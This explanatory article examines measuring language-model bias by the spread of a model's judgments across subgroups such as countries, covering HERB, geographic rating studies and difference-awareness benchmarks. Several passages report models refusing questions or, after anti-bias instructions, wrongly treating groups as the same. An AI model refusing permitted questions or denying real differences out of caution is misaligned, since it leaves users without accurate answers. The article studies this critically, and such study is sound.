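# Measuring bias in language models by how inconsistently they judge the subgroups of a category

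## What does a bias score for a language model measure, and what can an average hide?

Most researchers define bias in a language model as a systematic difference in how the model treats social groups, such as women and men, followers of different religions, or people from different countries. To measure it, they run the model on inputs that differ only in the group mentioned, and turn the difference in the outputs into a number called the bias score. This score is usually the average result for one group minus the average for another.

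A less common method looks for bias inside a single group. If a model judges Poles, Greeks and Britons very differently, a comparison of Europe with Asia may not reveal it. This method counts those differences as bias and measures how large they are. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed it in *HERB* for continents, countries and cities. Later studies, including *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026), applied the same idea to chat models with simpler statistics.

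### Word probabilities, chat models and masked models

A language model assigns probabilities to words. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your", and the remainder to the other words in its vocabulary. To produce text, the model draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next word.

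The probabilities come from training. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more likely. The model learns both facts and associations this way. If "he" often follows "The professor said that" in the training text, the model can learn to associate professors with men, even though nobody intended it to.

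A chat model such as GPT or Claude starts out as a next-word predictor of this sort. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, followed by pairs of responses marked to show which is better, and finally problems whose answers a computer can check. They also use these stages to discourage harmful responses, so the model's answers, and any bias measured in them, reflect both the web text and the later training.

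BERT and its descendant RoBERTa belong to a different family, the masked models. BERT's training procedure picks out 15% of the words or word pieces in a text, hides most of them, and has the model predict what was there from the words on both sides. Jurafsky and Martin point out that people do not use masked models to generate text. A researcher can therefore give BERT a finished sentence about the Portuguese and read off the probability it assigns to each word, but cannot ask it to write about them.

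### From a template to a score

Researchers can isolate the effect of a name with a template, which is a fixed sentence with slots. Li and colleagues used "People in [region] are [description]", filling the first slot with the names of continents, countries and cities and the second with adjectives and occupations. If a model gives "People in Norway are honest" a higher likelihood than "People in Kenya are honest", the name must account for the difference, because nothing else in the sentence changed. Researchers can also ask a chat model directly. Di and colleagues had six chat models rate the residents of each of China's 34 provincial-level regions from 1 to 5 on traits such as friendliness.

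Templates tend to be repetitive in grammar and meaning, according to the survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), and scores built on word probabilities may correlate only weakly with biases in the tasks people use a model for. A template test can show that a name changes the output, but not how much that change matters to a job applicant.

The survey also gives the general form of a fairness test between groups. Pick some statistic M, compute it for group G and for group G′, and require that

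|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest gap one is willing to tolerate. When M is an average, the quantity between the bars is a mean-difference score: the average result for one group minus the average for another group, or minus some baseline.

Some scores, such as the log-probability bias score that Kurita and colleagues introduced in 2019 for masked models, adjust the results before subtracting them. In an invented example, a model fills the blank in "___ is a nurse" with "he" at probability 0.2 and "she" at 0.6. Part of that gap may only reflect how often the model produces each word in general, so the score first divides each probability by the word's probability when the occupation is also hidden, here 0.6 for "he" and 0.3 for "she". The result is log(0.2/0.6) − log(0.6/0.3), about −1.8 with natural logarithms. "Nurse" makes "he" a third as likely as usual and "she" twice as likely,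 and the score combines the two shifts into one number.

Subtraction works best with two groups, which is the case researchers have mostly considered. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on social bias and found that many of the metrics allowed only two groups, typically male and female or white and non-white. When there are more, researchers have to decide how to combine them. For nationality, Czarnowska and colleagues sorted countries into six groups by GDP. This sensibly keeps the experiment manageable, but a metric that reduces each group to one average cannot detect differences between countries in the same group.

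The same thing can happen in tests of commercial products. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* examines whether a user's name affects the answers, comparing two genders and four races and ethnicities (Black, Asian, Hispanic and White). A single result for "Asian" has to represent Indian, Korean and Filipino names.

### Two continents with the same average

A category is a group that contains smaller groups, called subgroups, as a continent contains countries. Spread, or dispersion, is how far apart the subgroups' results are, whichever formula is used to measure it.

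Now take two continents with two countries each, and let a model score every country on some trait from 0 to 10.

| Continent | Scores of its countries | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 8 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 5 and 5 | 5 | 0 |

The mean-difference score is 5 − 5 = 0, which indicates no bias, but the model puts the two countries of continent A 6 points apart on a 10-point scale. The average of 5 describes neither country, because one lies 3 below it and the other 3 above, and these deviations cancel. If an update to the model moved continent A's scores to 1 and 9, the mean-difference score would still be zero. A measure of spread avoids this cancellation because it adds up or compares distances, which cannot be negative. The simplest such measure is in the last column of the table, and it is 6 for A and 0 for B.

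Spread also misses differences between continents. If the model had scored both countries of A at 2 and both countries of B at 8, the spread inside each continent would be zero, while the mean-difference score would be 6.

Subtraction would have shown the gap of 6 between A's two countries if the researcher had compared them with each other. With two countries, that comparison is enough. But the 34 regions in the study by Di and colleagues form 561 pairs, too many differences for anyone to take in for every trait and every model. A spread summarises them without first merging the regions into larger blocks.

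### The United Kingdom on RoBERTa's map

A test with the word "bald" motivated the idea. Li and colleagues put the word into their template, had RoBERTa score the sentence for regions all over the world, and coloured a map by the results. RoBERTa gave a low likelihood to "Europe" and most European countries, but a high one to the United Kingdom. Anyone who had tested only the continent would have found no particular association between Europeans and baldness, and would have missed the high score for the United Kingdom. Li and colleagues concluded that testing only large regions can hide bias in the smaller ones.

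Unlike the averages in the example of the two continents, RoBERTa's figure for "Europe" on the map is the likelihood of a sentence that contains the word "Europe". It is not calculated from the figures for European countries, so it need not match them. In most cases a continent's figure did roughly match those of its countries, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the model had learned which countries belong to which continent. A bias score can therefore hide a subgroup either by averaging it with others or by testing only the name of the category.

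The map provides limited evidence by itself because it covers only one adjective in one template. The British result could also come from the country's name. The likelihood is an average over every word in the sentence, including the name, and "United" makes "Kingdom" easy to predict. This could raise the average even if the model doesn't associate British people with baldness. Checking whether the United Kingdom also scores high for "punctual" or "shy" would help test this explanation. The full HERB measure does use a long list of descriptions, which it combines before comparing regions.

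RoBERTa also dates from 2019, and it is a masked model, which people don't use for conversation. Its map helps explain where the idea came from but is no guide to current systems.

Averages hide just as much in current systems. In the ratings that Di and colleagues collected, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gave the 34 Chinese regions an average of 3.74 for friendliness, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave them 3.75. But GLM-5.2's highest and lowest regions were 2.90 points apart on a scale that spans only 4, while Claude Sonnet 5's were 1.20 apart. The standard deviation, roughly the distance of a typical region from the average, was 0.69 for GLM-5.2 and 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 5. This example compares two models judging one country's regions, while the invented one compared one model's judgments of two continents, but the averages hide the same kind of difference.

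In another part of the same study, the average score gives no information about bias. Di and colleagues had each model choose between two candidates who were identical except for their home region, for every pair of regions and in both orders. A region's score was the share of its comparisons that its candidate won. Every choice produces one winner and one loser, so the average over all regions must be 0.5, whether the model picks at random or always chooses the candidate from one favoured region. In some of the tests, one region won every comparison it entered while another won none.

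### Inconsistent between groups, or inconsistent between attempts

Li and colleagues call this sort of disagreement among subgroups "inconsistency". The term is easy to misunderstand because, with chat models, people more often use it to mean that the answer changes when you ask the same question twice.

That happens because a chat model normally picks its words at random, according to their probabilities, and this randomness has nothing to do with social groups. In the textbook example, "all" has a probability of 0.44, so it comes up a little under half the time. Developers can make the choice less random by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the most likely words even more likely. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all" to 0.95. A program that always picks the most likely word produces the same text every time it receives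 the same input.

A model can have either kind of inconsistency without the other. If it scores A's two countries at 2 and 8 every time, it is perfectly repeatable but still treats them very differently. RoBERTa's map is like this, and it is repeatable because computing the likelihood of a given sentence involves no random draw. A model that gave every country a random number between 2 and 8 would rarely repeat its scores, but it wouldn't systematically favour any country.

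A single round of questions cannot distinguish these two models. The random one might by chance give one country a 3 and its neighbour a 7, and the gap would look like bias. Di and colleagues therefore ran each evaluation five times and used the averages, which reduces the random part of the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

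## Why would disagreement among subgroups count as bias?

Li and colleagues define regional bias as stereotyping people by the place where they live or come from, and they set two criteria for measuring it. First, a larger region's score should use information about its sub-regions. Second, if a model judges regions at the same level differently, such as two cities in one country, that difference should itself count as bias. Their argument goes roughly like this:

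1. Regional bias means stereotyping people by where they live or come from.
2. A model that judges the countries of a continent differently is judging people by where they live.
3. So those differences are bias, and larger differences are more bias.
4. A score for the continent that leaves out its countries can miss this bias.
5. So the continent's score should measure how far apart the model's judgements of its countries are.

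The second criterion is needed to justify measuring spread, because a researcher could meet the first by averaging the countries' scores or by reporting only the country that the model treats worst. The second criterion depends on a premise that Li and colleagues leave unstated, that the model ought to judge the countries alike. Without that premise, step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2, because a judgement can differ between two countries for a good reason.

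The paper says that RoBERTa's map of baldness hardly fits the facts, though it gives no figures for baldness by country. If the facts are relevant, a map that fit them would presumably not be biased. But the formula has no term for the facts, so it would give an accurate map and an inaccurate one the same score if the distances between countries were the same.

Step 5 has a smaller gap. Suppose a model rates every European country 7 out of 10 for honesty except one, which it rates 2. Li and colleagues would say the model has more bias on Europe, although only one country's people are worse off. "Inconsistent within Europe" would describe this better than "biased against Europe".

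### The same premise in a lending test

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, state the premise that Li and colleagues leave out. They call a model socially unbiased if it responds identically to identical "hard inputs", meaning measurable facts, regardless of any sign of group membership. In their simplest test, the prompt describes a Black or white man seeking a loan at a bank, with a credit score that they vary from 500 to 850, and asks what interest rate the bank should offer him. If the rate changes when only his race changes, the model is biased by their definition. They treat fairness as a separate question and note that a model can be unfair without showing this kind of bias.

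The definition is convincing here because the credit score gives a lender the information it is supposed to use, so race should not affect the rate. The same goes for the hiring choices that Di and colleagues gave their models, where the two candidates differed only in home region.

A strict reading of the definition seems too strong for a sentence like "People in Norway are honest", which has no hard inputs. The model has only the country's name to judge by, so every country would have to get the same score for every description, including "tall" and "Lutheran". It is wrong to mark down a job applicant for being Norwegian, but it doesn't follow that Norwegians and Kenyans are alike in every respect, or that a model should describe them as if they were.

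### Some differences are true

*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna et al., 2024) tested how much of the spread in a model's ratings reflects real differences. The researchers gave five chat models the coordinates, address and surroundings of places around the world, and asked them to rate each place from 0.0 to 9.9 on several topics. Six of the topics have known answers: infant mortality, population density, the share of built-up land, light at night, temperature and rainfall.

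Spearman's rank correlation was used to compare the ratings with the facts. It ranks the places once by the model's rating and once by the true figure, then measures how well the two orders agree. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and reversed orders give −1. The highest correlation was 0.89, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on temperature. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.85 on infant mortality and 0.84 on population density. These figures use the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. Using the single most likely rating instead usually gave somewhat lower correlations.

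Accurate ratings have to be spread out, because the places differ. Manvi and colleagues measured the spread with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a rating from the mean of all the ratings. Averaged over the models, it was 1.91 for infant mortality and 0.41 for the morality of residents. If spread alone were bias, the models would be more than four times as biased about infant mortality as about morality, even though their infant mortality ratings track official data well. The strongest objection to the premise is that spread reflects both knowledge and prejudice, and the mean absolute deviation doesn't separate them.

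The morality ratings are still worrying. Manvi and colleagues also asked for ratings of residents' likability, attractiveness, intelligence and work ethic, and argued that an unbiased model would rate every place the same on such topics, or rate them at random. Instead, the ratings tended to rise with infant survival, which the researchers used as a proxy for socioeconomic conditions. The correlation reached 0.70 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on intelligence. For Gemini Pro, it was 0.67 on intelligence, 0.65 on work ethic and 0.63 on morality.

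GPT-4 Turbo looked much better when measured by its most likely rating, with a correlation of only 0.10 for morality, because that rating was nearly the same everywhere. With the expected rating, the correlation rose to 0.55. The model rated richer places slightly higher, but rounding mostly hid the difference.

The models don't appear to rate rich places higher on every question. When Manvi and colleagues asked about topics that should have almost nothing to do with geography, such as body temperature and the flux of solar neutrinos (particles from the sun), the models showed little agreement about which places should rank high.

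The ratings also matched some more ordinary answers. Manvi and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, whether to visit Africa or Europe. It chose Africa in all 30 trials about safaris, wildlife and deserts, but in none of the 50 about meeting likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working people. A bias score ought to catch a preference like the one about people, but almost nobody would want to remove the one about safaris, wildlife and deserts.

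### A bias score that uses spread but doesn't stop there

For the sensitive topics, Manvi and colleagues combined spread with two other quantities:

B = ρ(x, y) · MAD(x) · a²

Here x is the list of the model's ratings, and y is the "anchor", the real-world quantity that the researcher suspects the ratings of following, in this case infant survival. ρ is the Spearman correlation between the two. MAD is the mean absolute deviation,

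MAD(x) = (1/n) · Σ |xᵢ − x̄|,

where n is the number of ratings and x̄ is their mean. The last quantity, a, is the share of questions that the model answered instead of refusing.

Gemini Pro's ratings of morality had a correlation of 0.63, a mean absolute deviation of 1.23 and an answer rate of 1, so the score is 0.63 × 1.23 × 1² ≈ 0.77, the highest in the study. Mixtral 8x7B's ratings of intelligence had a correlation of 0.65 and a deviation of 0.65, which would give 0.42 if it had answered every question. It answered only 67% of them, so the score is multiplied by 0.67² and falls to 0.19. Manvi and colleagues wanted to reward refusals, but it is debatable whether refusing a third of the questions should cut a model's score by more than half.

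A model can therefore score zero by giving every place the same rating, by refusing every question, or by giving ratings uncorrelated with the anchor. Random ratings come out as unbiased however far apart they are, although Li and colleagues' measure would count them as bias.

A score anchored to infant survival can miss biases unrelated to it. Suppose a model consistently gives low morality ratings to countries with a certain majority religion, some of them rich and some poor. The correlation between the ratings and infant survival could be close to zero, and the score would be too. Manvi and colleagues acknowledge that testing every possible attribute is impractical, and suggest changing the anchor to look for other biases. But a researcher has to think of religion before using it as an anchor. A plain measure of spread would pick up the pattern even if nobody suspected it, although it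 would also pick up true differences and random ones.

### Questions with no right answer

The models in that study date from 2023. *The silicon gaze*, by Kerche, Zook and Graham, reports a much larger test of a later model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which they sent 20.3 million questions between March and May 2025. For each question, the model had to choose between two places, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The questions covered 311 comparisons, from safety to the quality of bread, and 197 countries, along with states, cities and neighbourhoods in a few places.

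The model judged every pair of countries twice, once in each order. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose the other country both times, and got no points if the answers conflicted. Each country was compared with 196 others, so its total could range from −196 to 196. A model that always picked the first country named would leave every country at zero, so requiring a choice doesn't by itself make the totals differ.

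When asked where people are smarter, ChatGPT placed all the high-income countries in the top group and most African countries in the lowest, with Chad last. Its ranking of Brazil's states showed a similar pattern, with São Paulo near the top and Amazonas and Maranhão far below. According to the University of Oxford's announcement of the research, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), the rankings of neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio closely follow existing social and racial divides.

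Kerche and colleagues caution against calling these rankings correct or incorrect. This is reasonable for many of their questions, since no official figure shows which country has better bread or better "vibes". The objection that the rankings may reflect true differences is weak when there is no fact for the model to get right.

Kerche and colleagues also describe proxy bias, which can arise even when a ranking follows real data. The model replaces a quality that is hard to measure with something countable. GPT-4o-mini ranked the United States and Israel high for "entrepreneurial spirit", and the researchers suspect that the model was relying on the density of venture capital. Countries with many small informal businesses would then score low because no one counts those businesses. The ranking could match the investment data perfectly and still be unfair. This is an interpretation of the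 maps, since the researchers didn't test the rankings statistically against such indicators, but it shows that a true difference can justify a ranking only if it is also relevant to the question.

Proxy bias is one of five types in their typology. Availability bias favours places with plenty of accessible text, mostly in English. Pattern bias comes from words that often occur together, trope bias repeats familiar stereotypes, and averaging bias merges varied sources into one summary and so overlooks differences within a group. All of these except averaging bias would tend to make a model's judgments of subgroups differ more. Averaging bias could make those judgments more alike, so a small spread isn't proof that a model is free of bias either.

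### When a model should treat groups differently

Some researchers go further and argue that treating groups alike can be a failure. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups. They object that some differences are matters of law or fact. The United States military draft, for example, applies only to men.

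They sort bias tests by what the questions ask. Descriptive tests ask about the world as it is, such as whether Togo or Sierra Leone had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010. Normative tests ask how things should be, such as who should get a loan. Correlation tests don't specify which kind of answer they want. Their example compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", where the prompts don't specify whether to reflect current employment or an ideal.

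The template "People in [region] are [description]" looks like a correlation test under this classification. Wang and colleagues consider such tests useful for finding things to investigate, but too underspecified to show whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should. They point out that associating women with shopping may seem harmful, yet a model needs to know of the association to recognise the stereotype. Likewise, a model that assigns a high likelihood to "People in Scotland are stingy" could have learned a prejudice, or only what people often write.

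Their own benchmarks contain 2,000 questions each, with three possible answers: one group, the other group, or no difference. In half of the questions the right answer is to distinguish between the groups, and in the other half it is to treat them the same. Let A be the number of correct answers in the first half, B the number that name the wrong group, and C the number that wrongly treat the groups the same. In the second half, D and E are the numbers of answers that wrongly name one group or the other. The two scores are

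DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E).

DiffAware is the share of real distinctions that the model gets right. CtxtAware falls when the model also makes distinctions where none are called for. A model that always answers "no difference" has a DiffAware of 0, although its answers would show no spread. A model that names the right group in all 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, but also names a group in all 1,000 that don't, has a DiffAware of 1 and a CtxtAware of 1,000/2,000 = 0.5.

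Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. Telling a model to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged more distinctions raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

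Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the normative half of the benchmarks on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's DiffAware score was 17% on judging which assumptions are more harmful, 27% on judging which phrases are more harmful, 40% on cultural appropriation and 77% on affirmative action. Guessing would give 33%. When they had Luna answer the affirmative action questions a second time, mostly with an instruction to avoid bias, its score fell from 77% to an average of 25%.

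Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier to apply. To test this, they had each model decide whether group membership was relevant before answering. On affirmative action, this raised GPT-5.6 Luna's DiffAware from 77% to 90%. But their accuracy figures imply that the model's success on questions that call for equal treatment dropped from about 44% to 14%. Much of the gain seems to have come from distinguishing between groups more often, whether or not it was appropriate.

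These results call for some caution because normative questions have contestable answers. One is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, and a model that answers "no additional effort" may be applying a different principle rather than missing a difference. Wang and colleagues accept that people may prefer other values for these questions. The descriptive questions are harder to dispute, and they are enough to refute the premise in its general form, because a model that judged all countries alike on every description would get many facts wrong.

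### Limiting the descriptions, or subtracting the facts

A defender of spread can respond by limiting the descriptions to traits where no difference is warranted. Manvi and colleagues in effect did this with their five sensitive topics. They did so because they regard any generalisation about such personal and controversial traits as biased, not because surveys had found every population equally likable or hard-working. The premise then becomes that a model shouldn't rank peoples by their morality, which is much easier to defend than the premise that peoples don't differ.

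HERB's list isn't limited in this way. Its 112 descriptions cover intelligence, appearance, strength, morality and occupations. Differences in morality words may well reflect bias, but countries do differ in how many of their people are farmers or engineers, and some differences in appearance are real too. Someone using HERB could drop the doubtful words, but they would have to defend each decision, and those decisions would affect the score.

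Another response is to keep the factual descriptions but measure the spread of the model's errors instead of the spread of its answers. In this invented example, two models estimate the percentage of people who live in cities in each of three countries.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Spread of the answers | Spread of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figure | 20 | 50 | 80 | 60 | – |
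| Model P | 25 | 55 | 85 | 60 | 0 |
| Model Q | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 60 |

The spread of the answers and the spread of the errors are each the highest value minus the lowest. Model P is 5 points too high for every country, so its errors have no spread. Model Q is 30 points too high for the first country and 30 too low for the third. Judged by the spread of the errors, Q looks badly biased and P looks perfectly consistent, while the spread of the answers suggests the opposite. The spread of the errors still misses P's constant overestimate, which the average error would show.

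Manvi and colleagues did something similar when they mapped the errors in the models' rankings. The models tended to rank places in Africa and India too low on population density, and places in south and south-east Asia too low on infant mortality. Errors like these count as bias under their definition, even though the rankings were fairly accurate overall.

The choice of reference can also reverse the verdict on a real model. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) distinguish an ideal reference, such as equal treatment, from an empirical one drawn from real-world data. They call a mismatch with the data "deviation bias". When they asked GPT-4o-mini to write profiles of people of a stated race, it made at least 96% of the people in every group liberal. The racial groups therefore differed by at most 4 percentage points,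 which is a very good result if the reference is equal treatment. But no racial group in the United States is anywhere near 96% liberal, so the deviation from the data was very large. Command R+, a Cohere model, made 60% of white people, 16% of Hispanic people, 2% of Asian people and no Black people conservative, a spread of 60 points.

Wang, Brignac and colleagues warn that an empirical reference may reflect injustice, and they use real distributions only as a descriptive baseline. If a country has few female engineers because its universities have turned women away, a model that matches the figures is accurate, but one might not want it to apply them when it writes a job advertisement. For traits such as honesty, there is usually no empirical reference to subtract. Subtracting the facts therefore works where there are good data and the task is to describe the world, while the demand for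 equal judgements is more plausible for traits on which a model should not rank people.

### Who decides what the subgroups are?

Even if a model ought to judge all the subgroups alike, researchers have to decide what the subgroups are. Li and colleagues used whatever a software package places one level above cities, and they note that these "countries" aren't the actual sovereign states. Kerche and colleagues used United Nations members plus Kosovo, Palestine, Taiwan and Western Sahara. Both lists are reasonable, but they may give different spreads even for the same model.

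In the earlier example, continent A's two countries scored 2 and 8, so the only pair is 6 points apart and the average distance is 6. If the country with the 8 splits into three, and the model gives each new country an 8, there are six pairs. Three are 6 points apart and three are 0 apart, so the average distance falls to 3. The measured bias halves, although the model's scores for the people living there haven't changed.

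Weighting the countries by population would prevent this. If each original country has half the population and the new ones have a sixth each, the weighted standard deviation is 3 before and after the split. The difference between the highest and lowest values also stays at 6.

Weighting doesn't help when the borders change. Suppose a country has four provinces of equal population, and the two in the north score 2 while the two in the south score 8. If a researcher groups them into north and south, the averages are 2 and 8, and the spread is 6. If the researcher groups them into east and west, each half contains one northern and one southern province, so both averages are 5 and the spread is 0. Geographers call this dependence on where the boundaries are drawn the modifiable areal unit problem.

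Kerche and colleagues faced this problem when choosing places in the United Kingdom. They left out the UK's regions because some, such as Scotland and Wales, are socially meaningful, while others, such as the East of England, mean much less to people. This difference matters especially for tests that rely on names. A model can learn people's stereotypes about the Scots, but few people have any about the East of England. A list that includes Scotland could reveal a bias that a list with only "United Kingdom" would miss, and a list of administrative regions could dilute that bias with names for which the model has few associations.

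Using smaller units doesn't solve the problem either. Manvi and colleagues found that, within the San Francisco Bay Area, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated residents of Oakland as less intelligent than those of wealthier Palo Alto and Stanford. A single score for California hides this difference, just as a single score for Europe hides the United Kingdom's. Every subgroup can be treated as a category with subgroups of its own, so a researcher has to choose where to stop.

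Mean-difference scores also depend on how researchers choose the groups. Czarnowska and colleagues sorted countries into six groups by GDP, but they could have used five or ten. The objection is more serious when researchers use spread to compare continents, because the lists may differ in length and in the kinds of places they contain. If Africa's list has over fifty countries and South America's has about a dozen, a difference between their scores may partly reflect the lists. Comparing two models on the same continent is safer because both judge the same names, but a different list could still change which model scores better. A researcher can check this by repeating the comparison with another reasonable list.

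## How is the spread of a group of regions measured?

HERB represents each region as a point in space and measures the spread of a group as the average distance between all pairs of points. For Europe, a researcher has a model score the same 112 sentences about every country, then turns each country's scores into a point. Li and colleagues then combine cities, countries and continents into one overall score, but most of the measure's strengths and weaknesses already appear in the calculation for a single group.

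### The 112 descriptions

Words on five topics complete the template "People in [region] are [description]".

| Topic | Number of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 20 | nurse, librarian, captain, financier |
| Intelligence | 25 | inventive, shrewd, logical |
| Appearance | 25 | bald, muscular, ugly |
| Strength | 23 | confident, timid, loser |
| Morality | 19 | honest, treacherous, punctual |

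Li and colleagues adapted the words for intelligence, appearance and strength from a list made for measuring gender bias, and the occupations from another study of gender bias. The combined list includes "voluptuous" and "hairdresser" but not "poor", "lazy", "violent" or "corrupt", which are common in stereotypes about places. If a model associates one country with violence and its neighbour with peace, HERB can detect this only through related words such as "gentle".

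Although Li and colleagues edited the lists to suit the template, some words still don't fit it. "People in Norway are nurse" and "People in Norway are assert" are ungrammatical, so their scores may depend more on how the model handles bad grammar than on what it associates with Norwegians. "Weak" and "strong" appear under both appearance and strength, so there are only 110 different words, and these two count twice.

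### A score for each sentence

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The sentence score is the average log-probability of the tokens:

f(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ log P(wₜ | S)

Here S is the sentence, |S| is its number of tokens, and P(wₜ | S) is the probability the model gives the token in position t. Suppose "People in Norway are honest" has five tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. Their natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.05, −0.69, −0.11 and −1.61, and the sentence's score is the average, −0.51. A score can't be above zero, and a more likely sentence has a score closer to zero.

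Li and colleagues took this formula from *Unmasking the Mask* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021). Researchers usually score a sentence with a masked model by hiding each token in turn, having the model predict it from the others, and adding up the log-probabilities to get the pseudo-log-likelihood. Kaneko and Bollegala instead leave the whole sentence visible, including the token that the model has to predict. The model can still get the token wrong because it works from a compressed representation of the sentence, which loses some information. In their test on a set of stereotyped sentences, BERT recovered 83% of the tokens and RoBERTa 99.5%.

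They objected that hiding tokens favours frequent words and gives unreliable results when many words could fill the gap. One of their examples closely resembles HERB's template. When they hid the last word of "All people from Morocco are …", BERT gave "pizza" a score of −12.40 and "thieves" a score of −12.87, so it rated the nonsensical sentence as more likely. With the whole sentence visible, "pizza" scored lowest, at −0.13, compared with −0.07 for "thieves" and −0.06 for "kind". These visible-sentence scores come from a variant that gives more weight to the tokens the model attends to most, while HERB weights all tokens equally. Both versions of the visible-sentence score also agreed better with people's judgements of which sentences were biased.

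### From scores to distances

A region's 112 sentence scores form a list, v′. HERB divides every score in the list by the list's length, ‖v′‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. The result is the region's descriptive vector:

v = v′ / ‖v′‖

After this step, every region lies at a distance of exactly 1 from the origin. Sparseness is the average distance between pairs of regions:

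c = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ ‖vⱼ − vₖ‖

where n is the number of regions and the sum runs over all pairs. The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2.

The calculation is easier to follow with two descriptions, say "honest" and "shy", and three invented regions.

| Region | Score for "honest" | Score for "shy" | Length of the list | Descriptive vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | −3.0 | 3.61 | (−0.555, −0.832) |
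| B | −2.2 | −2.8 | 3.56 | (−0.618, −0.786) |
| C | −3.0 | −2.0 | 3.61 | (−0.832, −0.555) |

The distance between A and B is √(0.063² + 0.046²) ≈ 0.078. A and C are 0.392 apart, and B and C are 0.316 apart. Sparseness is therefore (0.078 + 0.392 + 0.316)/3 ≈ 0.262. Most of this comes from the distances between C and the other two regions. C is the only region for which "shy" is more likely than "honest". Since no sentence score is positive, two descriptive vectors cannot be more than √2 ≈ 1.41 apart.

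The axes of this space are scores on descriptions, not the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), separates bias measures that use distances between such vectors, also called embeddings, from measures that use word probabilities. HERB belongs partly to both groups because it calculates distances between points whose coordinates come from probabilities.

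*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) describes a method that averages a model's final hidden states over each sentence, then measures how close neutral sentences about social groups lie to sentences such as "This person is trustworthy" and "This person is unreliable". The individual axes of hidden states usually have no obvious meaning, whereas a researcher who finds two countries far apart with HERB can look up which of the 112 words separate them.

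### What the scaling removes

A fourth region, D, with scores of −4.0 and −6.0 would have the same descriptive vector as A, because both scores are exactly twice A's and scaling removes any factor that multiplies all of a region's scores. The distance between D and A would therefore be zero, even though the model gives both sentences a much lower likelihood for D.

One advantage of this scaling is that dropping a topic from the list doesn't automatically shrink the distances, because the remaining scores are scaled to length one again. But it also makes large and small differences look alike. A region with scores of −0.02 and −0.03 also has the same descriptive vector as A, even though its scores correspond to typical token probabilities of 98% and 97%, while A's correspond to 14% and 5%.

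Real scores may well be this close to zero, especially for RoBERTa, which recovered 99.5% of the tokens in Kaneko and Bollegala's test. Slight differences in RoBERTa's probabilities could then produce HERB distances as large as those produced by much bigger differences in BERT's, which is a reason to be careful when comparing the sparseness of two models.

Sparseness also doesn't depend on whether a judgement is favourable. If A and C swapped scores, "honest" would become more likely for C and less likely for A, but the distance between them would still be 0.392. The distance would also stay the same if "treacherous" replaced "honest" and the scores didn't change. A researcher who wants to know which region's people the model puts at a disadvantage has to check the sentence scores.

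Using many descriptions creates a further problem, because a strong association with one word has little effect on the distance. Suppose one country scores −0.5 on all 112 descriptions, and a second has the same scores except for −0.25 on "bald". The distance between them is 0.047. A third country that scores −0.475 on half of the words and −0.525 on the other half is 0.050 from the first. A difference of 0.025 on every word therefore produces a slightly larger distance than a difference of 0.25 on one word. HERB was inspired by the high likelihood of "bald" for the United Kingdom, but a difference of that kind would barely affect the full measure.

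### How a rare name moves a region

Each of a region's 112 sentence scores includes the probability of the region's name, so a rare name may lower all the scores by roughly the same amount. Scaling doesn't remove this shift, because it cancels only a factor that multiplies all the scores.

Suppose region E differs from A only in having a rarer name, which lowers both scores by 1, to −3.0 and −4.0. "Honest" still scores 1 higher than "shy". But E's descriptive vector is (−0.6, −0.8), which is 0.055 away from A's. This is most of the distance between A and B, although the model associates the people of E no more strongly with either word than the people of A.

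If all three regions in the table had rarer names, their sparseness would fall instead. Lowering every score by 1 reduces it from 0.262 to 0.189, even though the gap between "honest" and "shy" stays the same in each region. The subtraction makes a region's two scores more similar in relative terms, so the regions move closer together. A model could therefore seem to judge the countries of a continent more consistently only because they all have rare names.

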